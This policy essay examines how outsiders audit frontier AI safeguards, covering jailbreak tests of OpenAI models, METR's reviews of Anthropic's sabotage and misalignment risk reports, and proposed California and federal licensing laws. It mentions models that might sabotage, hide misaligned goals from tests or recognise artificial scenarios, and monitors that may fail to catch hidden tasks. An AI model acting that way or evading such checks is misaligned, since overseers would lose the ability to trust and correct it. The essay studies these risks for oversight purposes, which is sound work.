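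Supporters of early audits can reply that criteria develop through practice. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented millions of dollars' worth of inventory and customer debts. Its auditors had not inspected the inventory or asked customers to confirm what they owed, because the profession did not generally require it. The next year the profession made both checks standard. If accountants had waited for perfect rules before starting to audit, they might not have learned which checks mattered.

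The same could happen with AI. After Anthropic's eleven months of unfiltered traffic, a sensible auditor would check whether the filters run on every route into the model. The Illinois act requires developers to publish their auditors' reports, including the methods used, and California will collect summaries of methods from the organisations it approves. Auditors could compare these methods and adopt the better ones, which would leave developers with fewer excuses for weak tests.

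This is a good reason to start audits before the criteria are complete, but it applies better to audit methods than to limits on risk. The accountants in 1939 learned how to check whether inventory existed, which is a question of fact. Financial auditors still don't decide how risky a company may be, and they can approve the accounts of a business that is losing money if it reports its losses honestly. Repeated audits may lead AI developers to adopt similar limits on risk, but a limit that suits every developer could still be too loose.

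## What outside reviewers can establish about safeguards so far

Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, but outsiders began checking frontier safeguards well before any law required it. Researchers have graded companies' frameworks, government institutes and private labs have tested the safeguards by attacking them, and METR has reviewed developers' full arguments that a model is safe enough. These reviewers have found many gaps, but they have rarely had enough evidence of their own to conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable.

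### Grades for the frameworks

Outside reviewers can grade a published framework without the company's cooperation. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "may consider", and the researchers published their reasons for each of the 780 scores.

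Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | 54% |
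| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last row matters most for adequacy because this area includes setting a limit on risk and explaining why the safeguards keep risk below it. A company that adopted the best ideas from every company would still score only 39%, so the leaders fall short too.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these grades measure whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. The invented company that accepts filters stopping 60% of dangerous requests would earn marks for its clear threshold, while a company with excellent filters and a vague framework would lose marks. A company may also fail to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results.

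Graders can disagree too. This study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The results differ partly because AI Lab Watch also counts things like safety research and model cards. Readers can't tell from either ranking whose biological filters are harder to get past.

The study has two other weaknesses. It graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this, and readers who distrust a score can check the reasoning behind it. Most developers don't allow such checks of their own findings.

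### Attacks on the safeguards

Testing a safeguard produces better evidence than reading about it. The table lists four outside tests of OpenAI's models and the main question each left unanswered.

| Tester and model | Result | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, ChatGPT agent | Seven attacks worked across the whole topic | Whether OpenAI's patches would stop similar attacks |
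| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.3-Codex | The institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours | How soon OpenAI would notice the same attack in public use |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol | The model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts | How much the other answers would help an attacker |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra with full safeguards | The model refused every request about evading DNA-synthesis checks | Whether a persistent attacker could get around the refusals |

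OpenAI can dispute what a successful attack implies, though it can't really dispute that the attack worked. The institute's seven attacks are consistent with the company's case for ChatGPT agent, which allowed for jailbreaks that OpenAI would find and fix. To refute that case, an outsider would need to know how often such attacks appear, how long they work before they are fixed, and what people get from them in that time. Most of that evidence is in OpenAI's logs.

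The ten hours are also hard to interpret because they measure how long the attack took a specialist institute. A novice might never manage the attack alone, but could copy it in minutes if an expert posted it online. A hundred hours would be more reassuring, but not necessarily ten times more, because one public leak would remove most of the difference.

Some outside tests that developers cite don't cover safeguards. For example, the long test of GPT-5.3-Codex by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation helps show how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, but not how much the safeguards reduce that danger.

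METR has also red-teamed the internal systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. In separate experiments described in a progress report, METR (2026) had one model review another's actions for signs that it was pursuing a hidden second task. How well this worked depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a good result may not last if the developer upgrades the agent but not the monitor.

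### METR's reviews of whole arguments

A reviewer who sees the developer's full argument can check whether the test results support its conclusion. METR first did this with a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

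METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in more detail. METR saw the unredacted report and a draft of an internal Anthropic review. It split the report's argument into 15 claims and rated separately whether it agreed with each claim and how good the reasoning was. It agreed or mostly agreed with 14, but found significant problems in the reasoning for seven.

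METR would not accept the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model might recognise that the test scenarios were artificial. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment could have missed something worse.

Anthropic and METR settled some disputes in private correspondence. Anthropic told METR that its automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic check of those. This, along with other new information, persuaded METR to downgrade the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks. That made METR slightly less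 worried about the result, but slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

METR's harshest review was of the section on models automating research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey could not distinguish an employee who thought the chance was 1% from one who thought it was 49%.

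Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also thought that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result.

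METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this. It agreed mostly because of evidence from outside the report. METR had run its own tests on the model, and the public had used it for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Before a release, a reviewer doesn't have months of public use to go on. If Anthropic had needed METR's approval to release Opus 4.6, METR might well have reached a different answer from the same documents.

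METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey, and wrote a second version of the review without the complaint. It also recommended a larger survey with an option such as "<1% chance". After its sabotage review, METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to update the public report. These are improvements to the argument, but METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 don't describe Anthropic strengthening a safeguard or withdrawing the model in response.

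### The part METR did not review

METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and acknowledged that it lacks expertise in those fields. One of those sections contained the more serious mistake. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes a "quiet retroactive downgrade" of that section's assessment after Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filters.

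A reviewer who saw only documents would probably have missed the gap, but one who could see the live settings might have caught it. Anthropic has since brought in SecureBio as an evaluator, which should at least help with the lack of biology expertise.

### Access on the developer's terms

The terms of METR's reviews depend on what each developer agrees to, and they have varied a lot within a single year. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its pre-release assessment, half of what the EU Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most risks. METR called the assessment preliminary and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

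Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal report alone when they reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on far more information. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

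| METR's subject in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | The report, a private supplement and correspondence | It could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Mythos 5.1 before release | Anthropic's answers and scores, plus a few tests | It could edit the summary |
| August report, misalignment | The internal report | It could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
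| Pace of Anthropic's AI research | Internal data and interviews | It could redact, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The last row shows the trade-off. METR learned much more than it had from earlier reviews but could share less of what it learned. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a fair concern. METR could still state its overall conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the public case rests on benchmark estimates, while METR relied most on material that readers can't see. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is more independent and understood what it saw.

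Other companies have set limits too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The pilot examined whether AI agents could start operating inside a company without its control. It covered one month, and each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose. The companies had no editorial control over the report, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. OpenAI set tighter limits on the Hugging Face investigation, which excluded the weeks when staff had decided to continue testing.

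In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access". The six are embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

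This should help most with adherence, because the evaluators can look for lapses themselves instead of taking the company's word. METR had to take OpenAI's word on some points when it evaluated GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's replies to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. However, a company honestly mistaken about its own systems would have given the same reassurance.

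### Independence, staff and money

Gyges (2026), the arrangement's harshest critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Anthropic announced the new terms a month after the essay appeared, but they don't fully address any of the three objections.

METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Money is less of a direct problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. But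 an unpaid evaluator still needs access from the developer, which it could lose by upsetting the developer.

METR's record suggests that these ties haven't stopped it from voicing disagreement. It published its rejection of the February argument while Anthropic held a veto, and in November it disagreed with the company about whether the July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. But it agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating each time, perhaps because the ratings were right. The public record doesn't rule out the possibility that the ties led METR to read borderline evidence more sympathetically.

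The staffing objection is harder to dismiss. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and covered one kind of risk at one company. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its workstreams in 2026. More money would help, but a new evaluator also needs people who understand frontier models well enough to notice what is missing, and many of those people work for the developers or used to. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at an AI company might leave too few reviewers. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

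Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily. The evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made employees less willing, including at other companies.

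### Models that outgrow the tests

Better access won't help much if nobody has a good test. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. They also found that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

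One reason is that METR needs skilled people to do each task to find out how long it takes. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours would require 4,050 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Another reason is that when a model passes nearly every task, testers can't tell how much more it could do.

Some abilities have no obvious scoring method either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that progress is easiest to track where a computer can check the answer, as in coding. METR therefore added tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. This is mildly reassuring about what the models can do, but it also means evaluators can't yet use the models to invent harder tests.

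Nobody can tell whether a filter is enough without knowing how dangerous the model behind it is. Pre-release test results also don't reliably predict how a model will perform in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

METR's November assessment left room for disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, about where the company had set the threshold, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the company's policy as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Someone who put more weight on the lower estimates could reasonably have disagreed.

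Reviews also go out of date quickly. METR began its official review of the February section on 6 March and published it on 8 May. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about half in those nine weeks. METR's conclusion applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and by the time the review was published, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

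### Rejecting an argument without certifying a better one

These obstacles matter less for an outsider who only has to check whether the developer's argument fails. The sabotage report identified eight ways a model could help cause a catastrophe, and its conclusion required the risk from each to be low. If a reviewer is 95% sure that each risk is low, and the doubts are independent, the reviewer can be only about 66% sure that all eight are low (0.95⁸). To reject the argument, the reviewer needs to show only that the claim of low risk is wrong or poorly supported for one of the eight.

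In reviewing the survey, METR didn't need to know the true chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher to see that a box marked "<50%" couldn't establish that the chance was very low. An outsider could similarly reject a claim that no universal jailbreak exists by producing one, without knowing how many others there are.

But access also limits this kind of review, even if the review depends less on the reviewer's own tests. Outside reviewers can reject only what they can see, and METR learned about the missing survey answer only because Anthropic told it.

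A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion, as METR thought one did in February. A rule that blocked a release over any flaw would block nearly everything, since a competent reviewer can find something wrong with any long document. A more practical rule could use METR's own grading. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion, and it gave no issue that grade in either of its 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6. But it wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information about automated research, and would have called some issues critical if the answers hadn't been good enough. If a critical issue could delay a release, Anthropic would in that case have had to supply better evidence first, without METR having to certify that the model was safe.

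## Proposals to give regulators the decision, September to December 2026

METR could tell Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, but it couldn't delay a release. Between September and December 2026, California officials, members of Congress and Anthropic proposed giving public authorities more power to delay releases.

The federal government was already moving in that direction without a new law. In June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By October the administration had what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework behind it, and outsiders did not know which models the framework covered. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,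 Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December the White House SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

### California's order and recommendations

Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September. He told the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for approving independent verification organisations by May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. He also gave the agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to the law:

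- placing verification organisations inside large developers
- having them verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works
- making developers report more incidents in which they lose control of a model

Under the second idea, verifiers would use "standards determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". Private bodies would both choose and apply the standard, as in the 2025 draft of SB 813. Two developers with identical filters could get opposite answers if they hired different verifiers.

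The agency's recommendations, released on 18 November, went further. The state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's announcement. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and release. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown.

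This is a better division of work than the one in the September order, because elected officials would answer for the standard and specialists would do the testing. But the announcement gives no figure for how much risk the standard should allow. And although a shutdown order could stop a model that was breaking into other companies' systems, it couldn't take back instructions that a novice had already copied.

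### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would rewrite SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and that the state's Department of Justice, under Attorney General Bonta, is a formal co-sponsor. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

The table compares the existing law with the bill, using the summary in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and Mowshowitz's reading of the bill.

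| | SB 53 | ASSURE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Who has the strongest duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Duty to assess risk | The developer describes its approach and publishes a summary of its assessments | The developer must assess catastrophic risk before internal use and before release |
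| Outside check | None required | Evaluators whom the state assigns work inside large developers |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Emergency orders | None | The Office of Emergency Services can issue them |

The embedded evaluators are the biggest change. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that today's evaluators mostly audit AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". Anthropic invited the six METR staff in and could ask them to leave. If the state chose the evaluator, a developer could not shop around for a lenient one.

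Evaluators with good access might have caught Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic, or objected when OpenAI resumed testing in July 2026. An objection would have helped only if someone with authority had acted on it.

The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan explains that the state could use emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one. Such orders suit an escaped model better than a weak filter that has not yet led to harm. At the invented company that released a model with a filter that blocked only 64% of dangerous requests, an evaluator would see that weakness before release. The company would have to assess the resulting risk, but the office's summary includes no maximum acceptable risk. Without one, the company could respond to the evaluator's report by saying that it had assessed the risk and accepted it.

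Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, though he expects legislators to fix some technical problems. He also endorses SB 27, a more aggressive bill introduced the same day, which would set a minimum that developers must spend on safety and security. Officials could easily check this spending, but a developer could spend the minimum and still have a poor filter.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December Congress had three major frontier AI proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. In September, Senate negotiators had wanted a plan that would override state AI laws while creating a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

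Representative Lori Trahan sponsors the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, who had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three proposals.

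The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, except for the last row, which is an inference from how each system works.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the developer |
| What happens before release | No general licence, but the government can block a dangerous model | The developer needs approval | Evaluators test the model before internal use and again before release |
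| Test for the safeguards | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator's conditions for approval | Standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| If the evidence is unclear | The model probably goes out | The model probably waits | It depends on whether the standards cover the doubt |

The last row covers the burden of proof. Suppose a developer's tests leave officials unsure whether a novice could get past the filters. If the developer needs approval, the model stays off the market until there is better evidence, but if officials must justify an order to block it, the model can be released. For rare catastrophes, where good evidence is scarce, this rule could determine the outcome in more cases than the wording of the safety standard does.

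Unless Congress provides otherwise, a company can usually challenge a federal agency's final decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act. The judge reviews whether the agency obeyed the law and gave a reasoned explanation, but does not decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore win in court because the regulator ignored important test results, and still have its safeguards rejected again when the regulator reconsidered the case properly.

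The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process" alongside strong oversight. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Most of the bill's other measures would not start for 18 months.

### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an earlier version of the Act, contains an unusually explicit test of whether safeguards are sufficient. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both.

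The July text also separates two checks more clearly than the Illinois law does. Each large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also face an assessment of whether their safeguards were adequate. Only a federally licensed verification organisation could carry out this assessment.

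To get a licence, the organisation would have to show the regulator how it planned to measure adequacy. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That would give verifiers a reason to be strict, which Illinois's auditors mostly lack.

The test permits more risk than it appears to. Suppose a model brings the public $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, a fifth of the benefits, so the model passes. It would still pass if the chance were 4.9%, or roughly one catastrophe every 20 years.

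Now suppose a $20 million filter would cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. The filter would prevent an expected $5 billion of harm a year, and a court using the Hand formula would find the developer negligent for leaving it out. The July definition, read literally, would not require the filter, because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk without it. The definition therefore allows more danger from more useful models, even though the people in danger may get few of the benefits.

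A simple fix would be to require both that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk and that the developer has adopted every safeguard worth its cost. Congress could also set a limit on catastrophic risk that applies regardless of the benefits.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, borrowing from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Developers would no longer set the capability thresholds or the matching safeguards, but a list of approved AI safeguards would go out of date much faster than a list of laboratory equipment.

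### From Anthropic's draft bill to Amodei's plan

Anthropic proposed two quite different government powers within about six weeks. In October it confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill that would let a judge in Washington, DC, halt a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a halt would require an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

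The word "imminent" would exclude much of the risk that safeguards exist to control. A model with a weak biological filter might create a 1% chance of an attack each year, and nobody could name a likely attacker or date. That risk might well be unacceptable, but the government would struggle to show that any attack was imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. The criticism seems fair, at least for risks that build up slowly.

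In November Dario Amodei outlined a stronger proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

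Blocking training would let the government act before a dangerous model existed. But officials would have less evidence, because nobody can test the safeguards on an untrained model. They would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and the record of its earlier models.

### How a drug regulator decides

Since 1938, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged whether drugs are safe enough to sell. A company now needs FDA approval before it can market a new drug, and the approval procedure gives some idea of how a licence for frontier models might work.

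The company produces most of the evidence, through trials it pays for and runs. Before it first tests an experimental drug on people, it sends the FDA its plan and waits 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. The company can agree with the FDA in advance on the design of an important trial, including what the trial will measure. This makes it harder for the company to choose a flattering test after seeing the results.

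The FDA rarely repeats a company's trials, but its statisticians can rerun the analysis with data on individual patients, and its inspectors visit trial sites and factories. The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. Officials then weigh the drug's benefits against its risks, with no single limit that applies to every drug. They may accept severe side effects in a treatment for a fatal cancer but not in a headache pill.

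If the FDA refuses, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court. The court has to accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

The thalidomide case shows why the burden of proof matters. When an American company applied to sell the drug in 1960, applications took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within a deadline. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety. She didn't have to prove that thalidomide was dangerous. Doctors in other countries later discovered that it had caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. In 1962, Congress required companies to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug.

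A frontier AI regulator could copy much of this by requiring developers to agree on their tests before running them, hand over complete logs and let officials repeat the analysis. Anthropic's follow-up with five survey participants would have been harder to defend if the company had already promised a regulator that it would treat unclear answers in a particular way.

An AI regulator could not copy drug trials so easily. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the FDA can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. A developer can count how often testers beat its filter, but it can't repeat a year of deployment 3,000 times and count the biological attacks. The regulator would still have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed. It would also have to weigh benefits to a model's users against risks to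 everyone else, whereas a drug's benefits and side effects mostly fall on the same patient.

### Expertise

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and warns that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods "that do not yet exist". A licensing office would lack the same methods and would have to compete with AI companies for the people who could develop them.

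One reply is that a regulator can learn by rejecting bad evidence. Kelsey could see that the company's data were inadequate without knowing how thalidomide harmed a fetus. METR did much the same with Anthropic's staff survey.

This reply works well for an office that reviews arguments, but less well for one that must approve every model. If no developer can meet the standard because the science is too immature, a strict licensing requirement becomes a ban. Legislators may want that for the most dangerous models, but they should decide it openly. Otherwise officials could impose a ban by asking for evidence that nobody can produce, or avoid one by lowering the standard without admitting it.

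Embedded evaluators could give the regulator experience of how developers work. They would also make the regulator less dependent on what a developer chooses to submit.

### Delay

The FDA aims to decide on most applications for entirely new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review. METR found in November that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continues, the length will grow almost sevenfold in ten months, and a model could be badly outdated before it received a licence. A 30-day review would be much less of a problem, because the length would grow by about a fifth in that time.

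A delay also deprives the public of the model's benefits in the meantime. If a model would bring $50 billion of benefits a year, a month's delay would forgo about $4 billion. That loss may be justified if regulators use the month to find a serious flaw in the model's safeguards, but not if the model spends it waiting in a queue.

Much of the review can happen before the developer is ready to release a model. An evaluator who has spent six months inside the company already knows how its filters work and needs to check only what has changed. Regulators could also give less attention to small models that pose little additional risk.

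Requiring approval for every update to a safeguard would make people less safe by delaying urgent repairs. If a jailbreak spreads online, the developer should patch its filter the same day. The July version of the FRONTIER Act directed the regulator to define which changes to a model are "substantial", which is the right approach as long as urgent repairs don't have to wait for approval.

Slow legislation could do more damage than slow reviews. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. At METR's rate, the length of task AI can complete would double five times in 18 months, growing 32-fold before most of the act took effect. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately, but not yet the bill's full system of standards and inspections for judging when to use them.

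### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means that an industry has gotten a regulator to serve the industry's interests. Critics also use it when a large company asks for rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

If evaluators and paperwork cost every covered developer $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of a $10 billion AI research budget but more than 3% of a $150 million one. The ASSURE Act's strongest duties would apply to a company with the smaller budget even if it had almost no revenue. The bill would also cover more companies than the current law (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Charging developers in proportion to their spending would largely even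 out this burden.

Mowshowitz replies that the California bills put their meaningful restrictions only on frontier developers, so they would hold back OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rather than protect them. This argument is persuasive about small start-ups but less so about competition between the leaders, because a rule that slows every developer could help whichever one is ahead.

Anthropic's October draft arguably gave critics better grounds to suspect regulatory capture than Amodei's November plan did, because the draft would have limited the government's power to block Anthropic's own models. The November plan would let officials interfere with the company's training, which a company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to want unless it expected officials to be lenient.

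Embedded evaluators might eventually grow too close to the people they see every day. The FDA's relationship with drug companies illustrates the risk. Fees from those companies now pay for most of the agency's review of new drugs. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's treatment, although ten of its 11 outside advisers had voted against treating the one favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer. The state could rotate embedded evaluators between AI developers and stop them from taking a job with a company they had recently examined, though both rules would make the few qualified people harder to recruit.

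Even so, a state evaluator would have less to gain from finding the safeguards sufficient than the executives who decide now.

### Political misuse

A government that can block a model can use that power to punish a company it dislikes or reward one that does it favours. The SAFE AI Act would give the decision to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire at will. A phrase like "unacceptably dangerous" would give the secretary wide discretion unless the government's standards defined it more narrowly.

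Drug approval also shows the risk of political interference. In 2011 the US health secretary overruled the FDA's plan to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. More than a year later, in 2013, a federal judge found that the decision had been political and ordered the FDA to lift the restriction. A frontier developer that had to wait that long to release a model would probably lose its market, even if it eventually won in court.

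The current federal arrangement may be more open to this kind of abuse than a statute would be, because a company can't easily prove that officials treated it unfairly under a framework the public can't read. A law could require the regulator to publish its criteria, give written reasons and meet a deadline, and could let companies appeal quickly if it refused approval.

Publishing the test results with the dangerous details removed would also help. If the secretary blocked one company's model and approved a competitor's, a judge could compare how often each filter had failed under the same attack.
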